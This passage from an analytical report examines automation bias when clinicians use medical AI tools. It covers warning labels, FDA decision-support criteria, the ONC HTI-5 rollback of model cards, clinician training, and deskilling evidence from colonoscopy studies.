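Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning in the third experiment still stopped people from copying the AI's mistake later. They argue that, with the AI off, the warned group did not differ significantly from people who had never used it, while the unwarned group did. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, which is the comparison that tests whether the warning worked. The fall from 24% to 15% may be real, but this experiment can't establish it.

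The same problem affects the advice to state an error rate instead of an accuracy rate. People told "20% wrong" made fewer errors than people told "80% correct", but the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant in the part of the task where either might have stood out. The clear difference was between people told "20% wrong" and people given no figure.

One result suggests that knowing how often a tool fails isn't enough to prevent errors. After the first experiment, participants who had received no figure estimated that the AI was wrong 22% of the time. The true rate was 17%, and their estimate was closer than those of the other two groups, but they made the most errors. They evidently knew roughly how often the AI failed but didn't use this knowledge when they judged individual pictures.

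This suggests that a scope label could work better than a general warning. The AI in these experiments failed on one identifiable kind of picture, but nobody told participants which kind. With a message such as "often wrong when the colours are nearly equal", they would have known when to check. A label that mentions confusion does something similar for the sepsis score.

The experiments also couldn't show much harm from excessive caution about the AI, because the task was so easy. In the third experiment, people made about two mistakes in 60 pictures without the AI and about four with it, so they would have done best to ignore it. On a ward, a tool often catches what a doctor has missed, so a warning that discouraged her from using it could do harm. Vicente and Matute cite a study by Gaba and colleagues in which people trusted a fair model less when it came with a warning about bias.

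The online participants read the warning once, just before a task of about 13 minutes, while a doctor might see it thousands of times. But the doctor would know much more about the disease and could check a doubtful output against the patient.

The closest result among doctors is the improvement in the 2026 trial of behavioural nudges. But the display in that trial rated the accuracy of ChatGPT's advice for each case, so it was more like a triggered notice than a fixed label. It also didn't list what ChatGPT hadn't considered.

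Researchers could test the two-sentence label by giving doctors written cases with a sepsis score and showing them, at random, no label, a general warning that the score may be wrong, or the two-sentence label. In some cases, the patient would have an important symptom that the score doesn't use, such as confusion. In others, the score would already reflect everything relevant. Afterwards, the researchers would ask the doctors whether the score includes confusion. A good label should change decisions in the first set of cases but not in the second. If it made doctors disregard the score in both, it would be working only as a general warning.

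### When a disclaimer moves the blame

A disclaimer can protect a company even if it does nothing for patients. If a nurse practitioner did refuse Elizabeth Amirault opioids because of her Narx Score, Bamboo Health can point to its manual and say he misused the tool. But he may see the score at every visit and may never have opened the manual.

Sendak and colleagues complained in 2020 that nobody expected the people who develop and promote models to take responsibility for instructing users or for the consequences of misuse. A label provides instructions but doesn't make them responsible for misuse. It could even make them less accountable if a court or hospital treats the warning as proof that the clinician should have known better.

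There is a reasonable case for leaving the final decision, and some of the responsibility, with the clinician, because she can examine the patient and the software can't. One Dutch clinician objected to software that would give no prediction outside its approved age range, because some patients of 72 are fitter than their age suggests. AI experts in the same study thought blocking such predictions would be safest. A block protects patients even if nobody reads the label, but it also withholds predictions that might have helped some of them.

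How fair a disclaimer is to a clinician depends largely on whether she can act on it. She learns nothing new from "Always use clinical judgement", which leaves her responsible for errors she has no means of detecting. "Does not use new confusion" gives her something to check, but only if her workload leaves time for it. The hospital is responsible for her workload, and a developer can't fix it by rewording the label.

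### The FDA's fourth criterion

In the United States, a label can help determine whether software counts as a medical device. The law exempts decision-support software that meets four criteria. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings, it must work with ordinary medical information, and it must support a health professional's decision without directing it. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

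FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the guidance issued on 29 January, recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by providing:

- the tool's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for
- the inputs it needs, how to obtain them, why they matter and what quality the data must have
- a plain-language account of how the developers built and tested it, including the data and the results
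- relevant information about the individual patient, including what is unknown, such as missing or unexpected values

The first three can go in the documentation, but the last has to come with the output because it differs between patients. In one of the guidance's examples, software that suggests treatments for kidney failure shows how the patient matches the clinical guidelines and whether any expected information was missing from the record.

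In another example, software trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its label gives its purpose, users, patients and outputs, but the FDA would still treat it as a device because the clinician can't tell which information the software uses, whether the test data were independent of the training data, or which variables influenced the recommendation.

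Software that detects sepsis and alerts a clinician would be a device whatever its label said. FDA guidance lists it as one partly because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for an urgent recommendation. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for one example of software that predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it would regulate the same software if it predicted an event within the next 24 hours. At a public meeting in March, recorded in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), staff explained that time pressure, which used to count under both the third and fourth criteria, now counts only under the fourth.

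According to the guidance, urgency worsens automation bias, which fits Rosbach and colleagues' results with pathologists. But a doctor can be rushed in a decision that isn't medically urgent because the waiting room is full. The fourth criterion concerns whether the software is intended to let clinicians review the recommendation, and software can meet it even if few of them do.

The guidance says some developers may need to test whether users can review the tool's recommendations in practice. It also recommends putting the information that matters most for the decision first, with further detail available, much as the Dutch clinicians wanted. Developers may satisfy the law in other ways than the guidance recommends.

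The European Union's AI Act addresses the user's own tendencies more directly. As Vicente and Matute describe it, Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the person overseeing them can understand their strengths and limits, interpret the output correctly, override it, and remain aware of the human tendency to rely on it too much. The EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. Vicente and Matute object that current laws don't define adequate oversight or the skills it requires. Without those definitions, a developer could easily claim compliance by adding a sentence about AI's fallibility, which barely reduced errors in their third experiment while the AI was on.

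### America's disclosure rule and its removal

The United States also introduced a disclosure requirement through its certification of electronic record systems. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs the certification programme, and 99% of hospitals and 91% of physicians reported having a certified system in 2024. According to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation, the HTI-1 rule has required AI products distributed by record-system companies to come with 31 "source attributes" since 1 January 2025. These are facts about a tool's purpose, data and testing, and people often call the resulting document a model card. HTI-1 cited the Model Facts label several times, and Duke added fields to the label to match the new requirement.

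ONC published a new rule, HTI-5, on 28 October 2026. Its changes to decision support take effect on 28 December, ending the duty after just under two years. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) explains that the rule removes all the source-attribute requirements and the requirement to manage the risks of predictive tools. Developers may still publish model cards, but certification will no longer depend on them.

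ONC's *HTI-5 Final Rule* presents the changes as a way to reduce developers' costs and support innovation. ONC also argues that fewer requirements will increase competition and give hospitals more choice. Legal 500's summary, *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026), reports that the government estimates savings of more than $1.5 billion. That figure covers the whole rule, which also removes 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, so it doesn't show what the model cards cost. ONC expects developers to invest the savings in new technology rather than lower their prices.

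When ONC proposed the change in December 2025, it also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to the law firm Reed Smith. That objection has some merit, since Sendak and colleagues said from the start that their label needed rigorous testing, and the later interviews recorded what people wanted from a label without testing whether it improved care. But the requirement had existed for less than a year, which left little time to show a benefit. A hospital deciding whether to buy a sepsis model also needs to know where the data came from, even if none of its doctors ever reads the model card.

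ONC received more than 6,400 comments on the proposal as a whole. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the decision-support requirements as they were. The California Attorney General (2026) also objected, comparing the cards to nutrition labels. Other commenters warned that hospitals would have to check products themselves and negotiate for information that developers had been required to supply.

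ONC dropped many of the other removals it had proposed but went ahead with this one. Developers of predictive tools may still have some duties. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* advises them to check their customer contracts, any applicable FDA requirements, and laws against discrimination.

Hospitals can therefore still demand a model card when they buy or renew a system. A large hospital group has the bargaining power and the staff to do this, while a small independent hospital may have to accept what the vendor offers. Either could also ask for a contract term requiring the vendor to list the relevant facts the tool does not use, since neither Model Facts nor the CHAI template has a field for them.

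## What training changes

A line such as "does not use new confusion" helps only if the clinician knows what to do with it, which is one reason to train clinicians. "Training" can mean at least four things, and each should change something different.

| Training | What it should change | What would show that it worked |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge of AI | How readily a clinician checks any output | She follows fewer wrong outputs and just as many right ones |
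| Instruction in one tool's limits | Whether she notices that an output doesn't cover her patient | She decides better in cases outside the tool's scope |
| Practice on cases where the tool fails | Whether she can tell a wrong output from a right one | She does so on new cases, some weeks later |
| Keeping up unaided skill | Whether she would get the case right alone | She stays accurate with the tool switched off |

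A quiz at the end of a course can't show any of this. In Vicente and Matute's first experiment, the people with the most accurate idea of how often the AI failed also made the most errors. Confidence is no better a measure. Leroy and colleagues tested clinicians on autism diagnosis and found that they felt somewhat more confident with the software on, though the difference could have been chance. Their confidence didn't vary with whether the software was right, but their accuracy was 62.5% when it suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it didn't.

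### Twenty hours of AI training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that all the doctors in the Pakistan trial had taken a 20-hour AI course. Errors planted in the AI's advice still lowered their scores by 14 points.

The course may still have had an effect, but the trial couldn't measure it because no untrained doctors took part. If untrained doctors would have lost 25 points to the same errors, the course prevented nearly half of the harm. If they would also have lost 14, it did nothing. If they would have lost only 8, it made matters worse, perhaps by encouraging doctors to consult the chatbot more. The same group's later trial of behavioural nudges can't measure the effect of training either, since all its doctors had AI training.

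To measure what a course does, researchers would have to randomly assign doctors to take it or not, then give everyone some right advice and some wrong advice. They need both kinds because a course can reduce the harm from bad advice and still leave patients worse off. Suppose untrained doctors score 85% with right advice and 65% with wrong advice, while trained doctors score 80% and 72%. The course has cut the gap between right and wrong advice from 20 points to 8. But if the chatbot is wrong in one case in ten, untrained doctors average 83% and trained doctors about 79%. On these invented figures, the course improves the average only if the chatbot is wrong in more than about 42% of cases. A course that mostly tells doctors to be sceptical could easily have this effect.

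### Learning where one tool fails

Teaching doctors a particular tool's limits should have fewer drawbacks than teaching general scepticism, because they learn when to doubt the tool. The AMA's *AI Tool Evaluation Guide* (2025) lists questions that such teaching could build on. One is whether a tool for diagnosing skin cancer is meant for every part of the body, including the scalp and the hands. Another is which patients supplied the data for a score that predicts hospital admission. The guide also treats it as a warning sign if a developer gives no information about when the tool is more likely to fail.

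The guide is mainly for judging products, but a department could turn the answers to its questions into ten minutes of teaching. A dermatologist who learned that nobody had tested a tool on the scalp could ignore it there and keep using it elsewhere. That is a reason to try the teaching, but a list of questions can't show that doctors who know the answers make better decisions.

Clinicians who have been told once about an AI tool's weakness may still not recognise it on a busy ward. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends simulations in which the AI's advice is deliberately wrong. It also recommends that doctors make their own assessment first, check the AI's advice for contradictions, and pause when it conflicts with what they find at the bedside. It supports this with an experiment in which a biased model lowered clinicians'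 accuracy, which is evidence of the problem, but the experiment didn't test whether the recommended measures help.

This kind of practice is also tricky to design. Trainees need plenty of failures to practise on, but a doctor who has watched a tool fail in a third of cases may return to work expecting it to fail that often. An instructor could tell trainees the real failure rate and give feedback after every case, including those where they rejected good advice.

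### What experience protects against

Clinicians learn the opposite lesson from ordinary use of a reliable tool, and one well-known experiment began by deliberately recreating that experience. As *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a rating they believed was from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

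| Readers' experience | Accuracy with a correct suggestion | Accuracy with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was correct, experience made almost no difference to accuracy, so a department that looked only at those cases might conclude that the software had made up for its junior doctors' inexperience. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced readers were more than twice as accurate as inexperienced ones, but they still got over half of the images wrong. These figures don't include unaided readings, so part of each group's gap in accuracy between correct and wrong suggestions may come from the help that correct suggestions gave.

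How much experience matters depends partly on the tool's error rate, which the researchers chose. With 30% of suggestions wrong, average accuracy works out from the table to about 62% for inexperienced readers and 71% for very experienced ones. If readers behaved the same way with a tool that was wrong 5% of the time, the averages would be about 77% and 80%. They might behave differently, though, because they would have less reason to check a tool that is nearly always right.

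Later studies mostly found that experience helps. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6% among radiography students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested 20 radiology residents on written breast-imaging cases and found that being further along in training was very strongly protective (odds ratio 0.09). With so few residents, the true effect could be much smaller.

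It is less clear why experience helps. An experienced reader may know enough to see that the advice is wrong, or may trust software less. The qualified radiographers did trust the AI less than the students did, and the paper suggests that this could make them stick to their first answer. A short course could probably make students as distrustful of the AI as radiographers are, but it couldn't give them the same knowledge.

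*Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* argues that junior doctors are most at risk from wrong AI advice but may also gain the most from right advice. It concludes that they should have AI together with training and oversight. Withholding the tool would remove the benefit along with the risk. But the paper also warns that experience isn't a sufficient safeguard, so a senior doctor who sees the same output may miss the error too.

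### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

A clinician can reject wrong advice on its merits only if she could have reached the right answer herself. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) cites a survey of American health workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills through overreliance on AI.

The best-known evidence that this happens is from Poland. In late 2021, four centres installed AI software that marks possible growths during a colonoscopy, and it came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations from the three months or so before installation with those on AI-free days in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years' experience.

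Before the AI software arrived, the clinicians found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. After it arrived, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it. This 6-point fall (plausible range 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas per examination didn't change, though these were rare enough that a real difference could have gone unnoticed.

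On days with the AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. A trial run in those months would have shown a gain of about 3 points from the AI, although detection even with the AI was about 3 points lower than before it arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of such software for this reason. Comparing whole hospitals avoids the problem, because doctors at a hospital without AI can't have got used to it. AGA's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports on such a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies. Detection rose by 4 points at the facilities that adopted AI and fell slightly at the others. So the software seems to help while it is on, but this result can't show how well doctors at those facilities would do without it.

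The Polish study had no comparison centres, so something else that changed that winter could explain the fall. The study included 795 colonoscopies before installation and 1,382 after it. In Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests doctors may have been rushed or tired. But Budzyń and colleagues attribute most of the increase to the suspension of Poland's screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. If so, the doctors may not have been much busier overall, but their patients may have differed in ways that age and sex don't capture. The reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients.

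The two centres with the highest detection rates before the AI also had the largest falls. Some of that may be regression to the mean, since an unusually high rate tends to drop back even if nothing has changed.

If the AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have been making less effort rather than losing skill. Osmani doubts that people with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues also suggest that doctors become less motivated and less focused when they are used to help. They had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped show whether effort had dropped. A doctor who has stopped looking carefully needs feedback on her results more than lessons. The Polish doctors still did nearly half of their examinations without the AI after it arrived, so they were already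 getting regular practice.

Two other studies found no such fall:

| Study | Doctors | When they worked without AI | Unaided detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | 19 experienced | On AI-free days | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% |
| Norway | 6 experienced | After losing access to the AI | 28.3% before, 27.2% after |
| Norway | 7 less experienced | After losing access to the AI | 31.9% before, 36.3% after |
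| Japan | 53 | In rooms without AI, over three years | Did not decline |

The Norwegian figures come from *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), which followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. It measured the share of patients in whom the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. The AI raised the less experienced doctors' rate to 39.5% while they used it. When they stopped using it, their rate was no different from before, adjusted for the kinds of patients they saw. The tool had helped them but had not clearly taught them anything lasting. The experienced doctors' rate did not improve at any stage.

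This result doesn't contradict the Polish one as strongly as it seems. For the experienced doctors, the result could plausibly be anything from a fall to about 23% to a rise to about 31%, so a loss almost as large as Poland's is possible. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase, which came an average of about 17 months after the first. The extra practice in between could have hidden a loss. Pedersen and colleagues also point out that they tested doctors after the AI had been removed, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. A drop in effort might disappear once doctors know the AI isn't coming back.

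The Japanese doctors kept using AI throughout, which makes them a closer match for the Polish ones. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) reports that doctors who were already good at finding adenomas continued to improve in the rooms without AI, while weaker ones showed no clear change. But the study covered only one centre, and doctors can improve over three years for many reasons.

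Henry and East (2026) object in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* that doctors in the Japanese study found more invasive cancers without AI than with it. They suggest that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team reports 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 with it, in groups of equal size. The team answers that the cancers averaged 2 centimetres across, too large for the software to make much difference, and that the two groups of patients probably differed in ways the study hadn't measured. The team's explanation seems likelier, but only a randomised trial could settle the question.

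Learning with AI from the start might even build skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI did better on quality measures when they later worked independently. The study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so their individual abilities could account for the difference.

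A hospital can check whether its staff are losing skill only if it records how well they perform before the tool arrives. It should also measure their unaided accuracy directly. If a doctor can no longer get a case right alone, following wrong advice on it doesn't make her less accurate, so a test of how much wrong advice lowers her accuracy could make her look less vulnerable than before.

### Writing the problem down first

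One exercise combines an independent first judgement with attention to a tool's limits. For the 79-year-old woman who fell, a trainee doctor would work through it like this:

1. Before opening the sepsis score, she writes one sentence about the problem: "79-year-old woman on a blood thinner, newly confused a few days after a fall."
2. She opens the score and writes down what it estimates: a 4% chance of sepsis in the next 24 hours.
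3. She lists what the score could not know. It has no information about the confusion, what the daughter noticed or the bruise above the ear.
4. She marks anything on the list that would change what she does next. The confusion and the bruise call for an urgent head scan, whatever the score.

The sentence should protect her from anchoring, because she has a view of the patient before she sees the green label. The list should counter crowding out by making her go back to facts the label gives her no reason to think about. If she can't say whether the family has noticed anything, she knows to ask.

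This exercise is a proposal. Fogliato and colleagues and Everett and colleagues tested versions of the first step, with mixed results, but neither asked clinicians to list what the tool could not know, so their results can't show whether the list adds anything. Doctors could end up copying out the same three items for every patient. The exercise also takes time, so it probably suits teaching sessions and puzzling cases better than every score on a ward round.

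Researchers could randomly assign trainee doctors to do the exercise or to spend the same few minutes rereading the record. Some test cases would include a fact outside the score that should change the plan, and in others the score would already reflect everything important. The researchers would repeat the test three months later without any prompts, because a doctor who writes a careful list when an instructor asks for one may not do so on a night shift.
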